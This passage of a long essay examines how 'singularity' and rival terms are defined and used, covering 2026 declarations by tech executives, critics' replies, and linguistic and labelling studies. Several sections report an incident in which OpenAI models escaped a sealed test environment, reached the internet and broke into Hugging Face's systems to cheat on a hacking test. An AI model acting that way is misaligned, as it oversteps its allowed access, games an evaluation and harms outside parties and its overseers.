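The differences in definition matter when people state their views. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" and also expects a slow takeoff. These views are consistent under Good's definition but contradictory under Bensinger's, under which an intelligence explosion is a kind of hard takeoff.

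Soares added a more specialised term, the "sharp left turn". It describes an AI system quickly learning to apply its abilities across many fields, much as human intelligence turned out to work for physics and software although natural selection did not select for either. He worries that the system's good behaviour would not carry over along with its abilities. This could happen without recursive self-improvement. The term refers to a specific failure, which "singularity" never did, but nobody could work out its meaning from the words alone.

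### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition addresses Ladish's point because it describes an outcome. It also doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is, whether it improves itself or how fast things happen, so people who disagree about these questions can use the term to discuss the same prospect.

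One drawback of the term "transformative" is its vague threshold. In Hanson's estimates, the shift to farming made output double about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it double about 140 times faster again. A technology that raised economic growth tenfold would fall well short of both on that measure, but most people who lived through it would probably call it a revolution. Historians might settle afterwards whether AI had been transformative, but while it was happening, people could argue about it much as they argue about whether we are "in" the singularity.

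### Recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" names only the mechanism, so people can look for it in a laboratory today without having to wait for a world-changing event and agree on whether it has happened.

How much recursive self-improvement they will find depends on the definition, and Ord deliberately chooses a broad one. He uses the term "very inclusively", to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The system can edit its own files or build an entirely new successor, though the latter is only loosely "self"-improvement. The loop can explode, speed up progress by some multiple or quickly fizzle out. His examples of partly automating AI research include a 2016 project in which AI found better methods for training neural networks. By this definition, recursive self-improvement may have been going on for ten years, so people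 would learn very little from an announcement that it had begun.

Ord has a good reason to use a broad term for the loop. He wants to find out which loops explode, and he couldn't do that if the term already implied an explosion. He keeps "singularity" for the finite-time singularity of a mathematical model. He says futurists have used the word for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone", and he wants to avoid that.

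Keeping the terms separate lets Ord ask whether an intelligence explosion would have a singularity, a question that makes no sense if the two are synonyms, as they are in Chalmers's reply to his critics. His answer depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. Suppose it always takes a month. Even if every generation is a thousand times more capable than the last, capability is still finite at the end of every month. Now suppose that each generation adds only one point to a capability score, but the first takes a month to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many generations then fit into a finite time, here two months, and the score passes every finite level by the end of it. The singularity therefore comes from the shrinking build times. Since these probably can't shrink forever, Ord thinks a true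 singularity is harder to reach than recent models suggest.

### The meaning that lost its name

Every successful substitute for "singularity" refers to AI. That suits researchers who study AI risk, but it leaves out the word's earliest recorded meaning, the one in Ulam's sentence.

*We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023), a blog post, argues that "technological singularity" once had a clear and useful meaning. It was von Neumann's idea that technology improves technology in shorter and shorter cycles, until even the near future becomes unpredictable. Vinge then focused on superhuman intelligence, which the post also considers a useful idea. After 2000, people began using the word for a pleasant future in which human minds live on inside computers, which critics called the "Rapture of the Nerds". According to the post, this meaning took over and left von Neumann's idea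 without a name.

This history is too simple. The word's early meaning was never that clear, and some enthusiasts were already talking about a "techno-rapture" in the 1990s. It is also doubtful that the uploading sense took over, because in 2013 Yudkowsky thought the most common meaning was a general speedup, which is close to the meaning the blogger misses. But a word is missing. Ten years before the blogger, a supporter of MIRI's new name asked whether there was another snappy term for very big changes through exponential improvement in many technologies at once. Neither "takeoff" nor "transformative AI" fits, because some of those technologies might be gene editing or solar panels.

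The blogger had been using "whitewater world" for the unpredictable kind of change and "Skynet", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, for superintelligence. The blogger ends the post by asking readers for a better term than "whitewater world".

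## How common has the word become by 2026?

People in business were taking up the word "singularity" while AI safety researchers were moving to narrower terms. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", and that the company had operated on that basis ever since. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, grouped the letter with several similar announcements by technology executives. Tim Tyler had expected that nobody would ever date the technological singularity to a particular day. The Collisons did so within eight months, though they seem to have chosen 1 January because it starts the year, not because of anything that happened that day.

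In the same letter they called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The fuzziness is easy to document, but overwork is harder because it depends on how often people use the word and in which sense.

### Counting the word

Word counts from Google Books and news archives don't separate a word's different meanings. A count for "singularity" combines uses about AI with uses about black holes, mathematical functions, a sculptor's originality and Singularity University in California. Suppose a newspaper archive holds 100 uses a month, of which 80 concern physics or mathematics and 20 concern AI. If the AI uses triple and the others stay level, the total rises by only 40%, from 100 to 140.

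Searching for the capitalised word doesn't solve this. In July 2026 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, wrote it in lower case for the business magazine *Fortune*, and four months later Kahn capitalised it in the same magazine. Searching for "technological singularity" would exclude uses of the word in physics, but it would also miss Musk's and Altman's July statements, since neither used the adjective.

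Dictionaries separate a word's senses, but their editors usually wait for a use to settle before they list it. In May 2026 Merriam-Webster still had the AI sense of "singularity" only in an example sentence, not among its numbered definitions. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* had dated quotations for that sense.

In *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026), Oxford University Press named "slopaganda" the winner, meaning low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread online. The editors also shortlisted "doomerism", extreme pessimism about threats such as AI or climate change, after its use nearly doubled in a year. "Singularity" did not win, although the year's vocabulary leaned towards AI.

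That is weak evidence that the word is rare. The editors weigh a public vote and public commentary along with their own data, and the figure they gave for "slopaganda" measures growth. Its relative frequency rose by 1,300% in a year, to fourteen times its earlier level. The modern sense of "slopaganda" dates only from the end of 2025, when three academics introduced it, so it started from almost nothing. A word that already appears 1,000 times per billion words would need another 13,000 uses per billion to grow as much. "Singularity" has had six centuries of ordinary use and is a term in two sciences, so it could become much more common without standing out on that measure.

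Another clue is whether writers think their readers need the word explained. Business magazine writers don't explain "inflation". Kahn, writing on 21 November, still explained the singularity as a hypothesised turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. Quiroz-Gutierrez had explained it in his first sentence and called it a term "once associated mostly with science fiction". By late 2026, then, the word could appear in headlines, but the articles' writers did not trust readers to know it.

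### "The Gentle Singularity" and after

Altman's July 2026 declaration had a longer, more careful forerunner in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Nearly 600,000 people had read the essay by April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), a scornful piece about AI executives' pronouncements. Altman uses the word "singularity" in the title and twice in the text but never defines it.

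He does describe how it feels, writing that wonders become routine and then people expect them as a minimum. "The singularity happens bit by bit", he wrote, and so does "the merge", presumably of people with machines. His view is closest to Kurzweil's, which also has a smooth curve and a merger. Despite his opening line, it is far from the horizon sense, because he went on to forecast robots doing real-world tasks in 2027 and to describe family life in the 2030s.

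Altman also made a modest claim about how AI was improving. He wrote that existing tools were helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. In his first sentence, though, he used the word "takeoff", which Fortune (2025) described as a term of art for the moment AI begins to improve itself. Specialists use it more broadly, for the whole passage from modest AI to superintelligence. Under either definition, a reader who knew the term would have taken the opening for a stronger claim than the essay makes. Fortune also reported that some people accused him of shameless hype.

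Near the end, Altman remarks that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same observation to Live Science a year later, but he concluded that because the curve looks like that from every point on it, its shape is very bad evidence that we are at a critical point. Seth is right about the curve, and Kurzweil had conceded as much in 2006. Altman needed other evidence that 2025 was special, and the best he offered was what he called a larval version of recursive self-improvement.

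In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. *The New York Times* had already reported in June 2023 that Silicon Valley was facing the idea that the Singularity had arrived.

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more cautious. After Google's developer conference on 20 May, he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that he described current progress in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) as a dress rehearsal, not the event. His phrase leaves the singularity undefined but places it in the future, so it is a forecast, even though reporters kept listing him beside Musk and Altman as if all three had announced its arrival.

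Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, appears in the same lists, although his remark was about AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. On Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March he said he believed AGI had in effect already arrived. Shivam counts this among four declarations about the singularity, although the same article treats AGI as a milestone that could come first. By August The Week was reporting that Huang dismissed talk of the singularity, and of AI gaining consciousness, as speculative and "made up". His two positions are consistent if AGI and the singularity are different things, but anyone who had read the March remark as a declaration of the singularity would think he had reversed himself.

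### July 2026

On 22 July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's models had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

In an interview on the *Relentless* podcast that appeared on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and called it the moment he had waited for his whole life. He recalled that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it.

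Some reports put these events in the wrong order. TechCentral, a South African technology site, wrote that Musk "agreed" with Altman, and Shivam wrote that Musk endorsed Altman's framing, but the post Shivam reproduces is dated 22 July, three days before the podcast. The order matters a little because the reports made it look as though two bitter rivals had converged on a single claim, when they were not replying to each other and neither said what the claim was.

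Musk came closer to giving a criterion at the end of the month. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes a second post, in which he wrote that AI was already superhuman at many things and repeated that we are in the Singularity. If being superhuman at many things is the test, it needs a minimum number, because pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century. Seth set a much stricter test, telling Live Science that the singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything", and that excelling at even a large number of things would not be enough.

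Altman gave no criterion in the quoted remarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez used the 2025 essay to supply one and concluded that Altman sees the transformation beginning while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so each new ability could count as another sign of arrival. This reading is reasonable, but it makes the claim very hard to refute because both ordinary and extraordinary days would fit it.

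*Сингулярность уже наступила* ("The singularity has already arrived"), a 2026 article on the Russian news site Utro.ru, observed that since the essay, Altman had moved the conversation from the future tense into the present. He described us as already inside the singularity, without naming a year such as 2030 or 2040 as forecasters do.

### What the critics took the word to mean

Business Insider asked several researchers whether Altman was right, and most of them said no. Because Altman had not defined the word, each critic had to supply a meaning before disagreeing with him.

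Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that neither he nor Altman believed it. He cited Altman's prediction, made only the month before, that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Russell's inference holds if the singularity means AI taking over AI research. But if the singularity happens gradually, as Altman had written, then March 2028 is one point in that process, and Altman could consistently believe both things.

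Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Vinge would have agreed, since he expected fast progress without greater minds to yield only a glut of technical riches. But Yampolskiy's statement is false in the loose sense of the word that Chalmers recorded, so he was rejecting one of its established meanings as well as disagreeing with Altman.

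Nick Bostrom left "singularity" out of his 2014 book because people used the word in too many senses, but a reporter has since asked him about it by name. Besides drawing a comparison with a black hole's horizon, he said that current systems show the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their own work. He said using them is like having a brilliant, well-educated recruit who is always on their first day. His answer would have been just as clear without the word, as he presumably expected in 2014.

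James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, was the only one in the group to agree with Altman. He said the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could still shut the models down and that the models were pursuing a task people had set.

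Both men are partly right. OpenAI had an off switch, but a switch gives little control to people who don't know they need to use it. TechCentral reports that the intrusion ran over a weekend in mid-July, that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and that OpenAI identified its own agent as the intruder only days later.

Jackson also wanted the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself before he would call it a singularity. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly objected that AI systems "do not want anything". These may be good reasons to stay calm, but they aren't part of Good's account. His ultraintelligent machine only had to far surpass people in every intellectual activity, and he hoped it would be docile. A perfectly obedient machine that designed better and better successors on request would still produce his intelligence explosion.

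### Marcus's list

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had said what they meant by "singularity", and that nobody except him had bothered to ask. He traced Musk's talk of the singularity to 2017 and called Altman's essay self-contradictory.

He then tried the available meanings one at a time and found that the world met none of them:

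- An age of abundance, which Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis expect. Marcus saw no sign of it, and noted that firms which had boasted of replacing staff with AI were hiring again.
- Technological growth beyond human control. Marcus answered that people could still switch the systems off and mostly decline to out of greed.
- Humans merging with AI through brain implants, which he took from an interview with Kurzweil. This has plainly not happened.
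- A time when nobody can see into the future. He doubted that we were there.
- A machine far beyond any human, from Good's 1965 paper. He called the idea that we had reached this point "laughable".

For the last of these, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks included writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten.

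The absence of abundance tells us little, because abundance is a predicted result of a singularity and could arrive late or never. The count of two may also be out of date. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers from an unreleased model, and by Kahn's account they addressed more than 370 outstanding problems, so a jury might now score the discovery task differently. In any case, Marcus's bar is lower than Good's, because a machine can match the best human at a task without far surpassing every human at all tasks.

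His complaint about definitions has held up better. After he wrote, the Collisons used the word and admitted that it was fuzzy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave it a definition. He told the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had begun that year, and according to Kahn he quoted Vinge as defining it as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people will struggle to match. That is a real criterion, but it is weaker than Vinge's own. It leaves out the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge called essential, and people who struggle to keep up may still be coping. But Clark's co-founder Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", as Axios noted.

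### Three precise meanings

The declarations prompted many articles explaining what the word means. Several of the writers insisted that it has one definite meaning, but they disagreed about which one.

Shivam wrote that the word has "a very specific, very old meaning" and credited it to Good, who "described singularity in 1965" as a loop of machines building better machines. Good described this loop, but he called it an intelligence explosion.

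*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) takes its definition from Vinge's 1993 paper. Riemer and Peter are professors at the University of Sydney, and DT Next reprinted their commentary, which contains the phrase "precise meaning". They say the singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and a machine intelligence that exceeds ours. Vinge required only intelligence greater than ours, which he said could also come from enhanced humans.

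Magnus (2026), in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, also claims "a real, specific meaning" for the word, but gives a third one, the point past which people cannot predict anything. On this view the singularity is a fact about people, unlike AGI and superintelligence, which are facts about machines, so benchmark scores are almost no guide to how close it is. This is the clearest statement of the horizon sense from the summer. According to a note under the post, a human supplied the thesis, structure and definitions, and an AI system did the historical research and wrote the prose.

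Riemer and Peter's argument that the definition isn't met also has a gap, because Good's machine designs another machine and doesn't need to rewrite itself. They point out that a language model's internal numbers are fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. But a model with fixed numbers could still design another machine. Their better argument is that people still start and direct every round of improvement.

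Their second condition is a bigger problem. They say that asking whether AI or human intelligence is greater "does not compute", because the two can't be ranked on a single scale. If they are right, nobody could establish that machine intelligence exceeds ours, so the definition they called precise includes a condition that can't be checked.

Other outlets explained the word in one sentence. The table lists the conditions in each of seven such explanations, all published in 2026.

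| Source | AI surpasses humans | AI improves itself | People can't keep up, predict or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Yes | No | No |
| Axios | No | Yes | No |
| The Week | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live Science | No | No | Yes |
| Kahn | No | No | Yes |
| Fair Observer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Riemer and Peter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The seven explanations give five different combinations of conditions, two of them from the same magazine. Axios set the least demanding condition, "the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution". Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A reader of Axios could conclude from that figure that the singularity had begun, but someone who had read Riemer and Peter could accept the figure and still say it hadn't.

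TechCentral wrote that nobody was arguing from a shared definition of the singularity "because there isn't one". The two South African experts it asked both used recursive self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at Bridge Capital, thought it had started, and said that Claude would design and write the next version of Claude with human oversight only at the edges. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said he would not confidently claim that we are already in the singularity.

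Once the test was agreed, the dispute was about evidence, and TechCentral could identify what was missing. Writing most of a product's code falls short of designing a successor, which also involves choosing its architecture, training data and evaluation method. Sidley was making a forecast. Rosman added that the companies will hold much of the relevant evidence at first, so outsiders will depend on what they disclose.

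They agreed less than it seemed, though, because Sidley also used a different test. Sidley said the singularity is sometimes defined as the point when AI breaks free of our orbit, and cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that this was happening now. And if they had adopted Toby Ord's inclusive definition of recursive self-improvement, which covers loops where humans do nearly all the work, Sidley's claim would already have been true about ten years earlier.

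Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, suspects that the confusion is deliberate. He told Live Science that promoters confuse the singularity with AGI and with uploading minds into computers. Live Science reports no evidence of intent. Journalists mistook Huang's AGI remark for a singularity declaration without prompting from Nvidia, so carelessness probably explains much of the confusion.

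### The word in the autumn of 2026

By November people were using the word for things no specialist had meant by it. The Collisons based their announcement on commercial data. Stripe told Kahn that since January the number of companies incorporating through one of its products had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups were up 50% on the year before, the biggest jump it had ever seen. The typical new customer of 2026 was also earning 50% more than the typical 2025 customer had at the same stage. These figures from one company suggest acceleration, and a separate analysis of census data attributed a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025 to AI agents, but none of this requires a machine that is more intelligent than a person or that improves itself.

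*The Singularity Has Arrived*, in the Australian church magazine *Insights*, accepted that researchers doubt Altman's claim but suggested that society may already have crossed a "cultural singularity". It cited governments rewriting laws and universities redesigning their assessments. This even broader use of the word kept the idea of a threshold but put less emphasis on the machines.

Kahn's article belonged to a *Fortune* package called "Welcome to the Singularity". One piece in it, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collected six people's views on whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge their brains with it and whether it will ever be conscious. Kurzweil, one of the six, had made the merger part of his singularity, but Good's intelligence explosion did not depend on AI being conscious. In the package's title, "singularity" now covered more or less any large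 question about AI.

Other writers kept the old definition but accepted weaker evidence. On 28 November Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, described the usual idea as machines that outthink us, improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. He then asked whether the singularity might begin with something like the previous six days, in which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a historian used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. Bauschard, who writes about education, treated some of these as claims. But even if they all hold up, they are examples of AI doing mathematics and history, and his definition requires AI that improves AI.

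They fit Clark's meaning better, and so does the release of OpenAI's 722 papers, because it left people in at least one field visibly struggling to keep up. Some mathematicians said it would take months, perhaps years, to understand the proofs.

As the word spread, so did a distorted version of the physics behind it. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* introduced the AI sense through black holes and said that nothing past the point where spacetime breaks down can be observed. The limit on observation is actually the event horizon, which lies well outside that point.

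People arguing about the event itself had mostly switched to other terms. In November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, reported that nearly every discussion of AI safety its author heard in San Francisco was about whether recursive self-improvement was near and whether to slow AI development to prevent an intelligence explosion. The post opens by using "the Singularity", capitalized, for something that happens in Vernor Vinge's novels.

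## What happens when a technical word becomes common?

In 2026, "singularity" was going through what linguists call de-terminologization. Ingrid Meyer and Kristen Mackintosh used this name in 2000 for the movement of a word with a fixed technical meaning among specialists into general language. Popular science writers set out to teach people what a term means, but de-terminologization requires no intent and mostly happens unnoticed, as journalists, novelists and press officers use the word for their own purposes.

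In *When Terms Become Neologisms*, the linguist Humbert-Droz (2023) lists the changes that other linguists usually find when a technical word becomes common: its meaning becomes shallower, it turns into a metaphor, or people make jokes with it.

When a technical word's meaning becomes shallower, the word still refers to the same thing. Most people who mention protons mean the particles that physicists mean, even if they know very little about them. A word used as a metaphor refers to something else. When a French newspaper called the footballer Ribéry a "particle accelerator", it meant he was performing impressively.

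The difference shows when a specialist objects. A reader who fears antimatter bombs would probably stop worrying if a physicist explained how little antimatter anyone has made. But when another French writer called gold "the antimatter" of the money-printing press, a physicist couldn't have corrected him, because he wasn't making a claim about physics.

We could apply the same test to someone who says that we are in the singularity, by telling them that people still start and direct every round of AI improvement. If they take the claim back, they had a shallow version of Good's idea in mind. If they answer that they only meant how fast everything is moving, they were using the word as a metaphor, or at least in a much looser sense. The test works less well here than it does for antimatter, because physicists agree about what antimatter is, while Vinge, Chalmers and Kurzweil would each correct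 the speaker differently. Even a speaker who wants to defer to the experts has to choose which ones.

### Particle physics in the newspapers

Humbert-Droz traced particle physics terms through about four million words of French text published between 2003 and 2016. She sorted the texts by how specialised they were. Research articles and doctoral theses were the most specialised, followed by press releases, laboratory reports and popular science, and then newspapers. The period included the launch of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 and the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, when newspapers were likely to write a lot about physics. She compared the newspapers with the research texts, then looked for the same differences in the texts in between.

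Most of the changes had started before the words reached a newspaper. In one case, a newspaper and a press release contain the same excited sentence about a "fantastic era of physics". The newspapers she studied also repeatedly described dark matter as secret, mysterious or unknown, which she thinks can make the term itself seem mysterious. Her later study of the same field, *Term circulation and connotation*, found both positive and negative connotations in semi-specialised texts as well as in non-specialised ones. So it is too simple to blame journalists when a technical word gains connotations. People who ran AI companies made the boldest statements about the "singularity" in 2026.

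Other changes appeared only in the newspapers, and one of them came from fiction. One article described a novel whose villain wants to steal antimatter to make a bomb. The "antimatter bomb" also appeared outside reviews, in a list of threats humanity would face from 22 December 2012, the day after a supposed Mayan doomsday. The same list included an asteroid due in 2036 and "the fusion of man and machine (estimate: 2045)". Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045, and the merger is part of his account of it. The list gave French newspaper readers his forecast as one more threat, without his argument and, in the line that Humbert-Droz quotes, without the word "Singularity".

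Metaphors also appeared only in the newspapers. She found five terms that had become metaphors, including "free electron" for Bill Clinton and "dark matter" for part of the genome. All five were made up of words people already used, such as "matter", "free" and "particle", and regularly appeared in sensational contexts. She proposes that any term with both traits is likely to become a metaphor in the general press.

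"Singularity" has both traits, since it was an ordinary noun for centuries and now appears mostly alongside excited language. Phrases such as "cultural singularity" fit her proposal, but her evidence is a correlation across only five terms from one science in one language. "Singularity" also differs from "particle accelerator", whose parts show that it speeds something up. The ordinary meaning of "singularity" is oddness or uniqueness, which gives no hint of speed or machines, so readers have to get those from the surrounding text.

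### What "singularity" kept and lost

The word "singularity" has moved beyond its specialist use twice. Ulam and Vinge first took it out of mathematics and physics. They kept the idea that the rules we have been using stop working at some point, but not the function or path through spacetime that lets a mathematician or physicist check whether there is a singularity. Vinge then turned the metaphor into a new technical term by adding his own condition, greater-than-human intelligence.

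When business people and journalists picked up Vinge's word, they kept his image of a threshold and the feeling that there is no way back. They often left out the condition that the image illustrated, greater-than-human intelligence. Jack Clark's definition and the Collisons' letter, for example, both omit it.

In Humbert-Droz's corpus, novels and films affected physics terms only once those terms were in the newspapers. Vinge, by contrast, wrote his singularity stories years before his 1993 paper, so specialists never had the technological sense of the word to themselves.

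The Conversation's *'Woke' and 'gaslight' don't mean what you think they do* argues that when a precise term changes its meaning, people lose a tool for understanding an experience and telling others about it. The essay calls this loss "hermeneutical disarmament". To show how much a word can matter, it describes Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after her son was born and thought it was a personal failing until she came across the term "postpartum depression".

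When a technical word becomes common, the harm depends on whether another word covers its old meaning. "Meat" once meant food of any kind, and when it narrowed to animal flesh, English still had "food" for the general idea. Researchers who worry about self-improving AI can likewise say "intelligence explosion", but the blogger who had to settle for "whitewater world" as a name for von Neumann's idea is worse off.

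### Experiments with labels

Corpus studies show how writers use a word but not how it affects readers. To study that effect, researchers can give people the same description under different names.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the term used for software that makes or supports decisions affects how people judge it. In their first study, 397 English-speaking adults, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms with no description of the system: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" or "technical system". They rated how complex, controllable, familiar, tangible, humanlike and capable it was. Then they judged whether it would do better or worse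 than a human at thirteen tasks, from recommending products to diagnosing mental illness.

The second study adapted two short stories from an earlier experiment. In one, a worker called Chris is told which machine part to check in a factory. In the other, his calls with customers are analysed to judge his performance. Depending on the version, the decision came from one of six kinds of system or from "a manager". The 622 participants rated how fair the decision was for Chris and how much they trusted the decision-maker.

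In both studies, the term affected people's views of a system, for example how complex they thought it was and how much they trusted it. Langer and colleagues warn that studies of public attitudes to AI may disagree just because the researchers used different words, and that companies or governments can choose a word to get the reaction they want.

The result may not carry over to "singularity", for several reasons. The terms tested aren't synonyms. A robot has a body and an algorithm doesn't, so people may have been answering sensibly about different things. The participants also had little but the label to go on, so the design is closer to reading a headline than a long article that defines its terms. The team excluded people who couldn't recall which term they had seen (24 in the second study), whereas real readers often forget. The first study also had only about 40 people per term. Comparing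 two groups of that size reliably detects only large differences, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a term that seemed to have no effect may have had a modest one.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

An older experiment is closer to the argument about the singularity because it involves a public dispute. *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz, 2011) reports a survey of 2,267 members of an American online panel in the spring of 2009. One randomly chosen group read that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon sometimes called "global warming". The rest read that it may have been "changing", sometimes called "climate change". Everyone then used a seven-point scale to say whether they thought this had been happening. The table gives the share who at least leaned towards yes.

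| Respondents | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Others | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |

Among the four political groups, the difference was statistically significant only for Republicans. Most Republicans doubted "global warming", but most accepted "climate change". The gap between the parties shrank from 42.9 percentage points with "global warming" to 26.2 with "climate change".

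Schuldt and colleagues suggest that "global warming" is easier to attack because it implies rising temperatures, so any cold spell looks like evidence against it, while "climate change" fits both heatwaves and blizzards. Sceptics also tended to use the term that was easier to doubt. When Schuldt and colleagues counted the pages using each term on the websites of 26 American think tanks, nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" more often, and ten of the 14 liberal ones used "climate change" more often.

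The experiment changed more than the name, however. One version asked whether the temperature had gone up, and the other asked whether it had changed. Someone who thought the world had cooled should have said no to the first and yes to the second, so some of the gap between Republicans' answers may come from the different questions rather than the different names. Schuldt and colleagues think it unlikely that sophisticated respondents were distinguishing two phenomena, because the effect didn't vary with education. But people with any level of education could have noticed the difference in wording. The sample also didn't represent the American public, so the percentages describe only the panel. Later experiments with the two terms have produced results that seem inconsistent.

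Even so, the explanation about commitment fits "singularity" rather well. The claim that the singularity has arrived could turn out false under Good's or Chalmers's meaning, but hardly anything counts against it under the loose one. If people respond to "singularity" as those Republicans responded to the climate terms, a looser meaning would get more of them to agree that we are in the singularity, but we would learn less from their agreement.

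That is a guess, and the word's associations might have the opposite effect. Bostrom thought the word sounded techno-utopian, and someone who finds it faintly religious might reject even a modest claim that uses it. Neither experiment included the word, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

Researchers could cheaply test how the label affects readers by showing everyone the same paragraph, such as one saying that AI now writes most of one company's code. Some readers would see this described as "the singularity", others as "an intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement", and a control group would see no label. Researchers would then ask readers what they think has happened, including whether AI is now more intelligent than people and whether anyone can still switch it off. Half of each group should also get a one-sentence definition. If the definition made the groups'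 answers the same, writers could use the word freely as long as they explained it. If the answers still differed, the label would be affecting readers even when defined, which would be a better argument for avoiding it than anything in the record so far.

### How two companies pinned down "AGI"

"AGI" has become a loose word in public too. In March 2026 Jensen Huang said that it had in effect arrived, and many people replied that it plainly hadn't, but neither side was misusing the word. OpenAI and its largest early backer, Microsoft, needed a more precise meaning, because Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology originally excluded anything that counted as AGI.

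OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is more definite than the usual public use of the term, but two companies could still argue for years over what counts as "most". In December 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had instead agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. A simple office program might meet the threshold if enough businesses paid for it, while a machine that could do any human job might not if competitors gave a similar one away.

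In October 2025 the companies announced a different arrangement, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models and products would run until 2032, even after AGI. The announcement did not define AGI, but the dates limited how much could depend on the definition.

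So a word can be loose in public and strict in a document, provided that the document has its own rule. Vinge did something similar in 1993 by using a capital S in a single paper. But even with lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft ended up relying on a profit figure and then a panel. Someone who reads "singularity" in a headline has neither, and so has no agreed way to judge whether the Collisons were right about 1 January. We also can't tell from the contract whether loose talk about AGI has done any harm outside it.

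### "Super Intelligence" as an official label

Officials often have to name a technology before people agree on what it is, and some choose a plain description. As Langer and colleagues point out, the European Union's data protection law refers to "automated means". The European Commission's AI ethics guidelines use five names for such systems, including "algorithms" and "robots".

The White House, by contrast, chose an ambitious name. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could do all of that for an ordinary chatbot, without anyone having to decide whether any system was superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

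Four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. By the American account, both governments had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it, but the Chinese statement of 26 September, as *The Express Tribune* reported it, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments could agree to hold the same talks under two names, with the next exchange due by November. Diplomats often do this, and it works because each side knows which meetings the other means. But if the two governments had promised to act once superintelligence arrived, they would need to agree on what it was.

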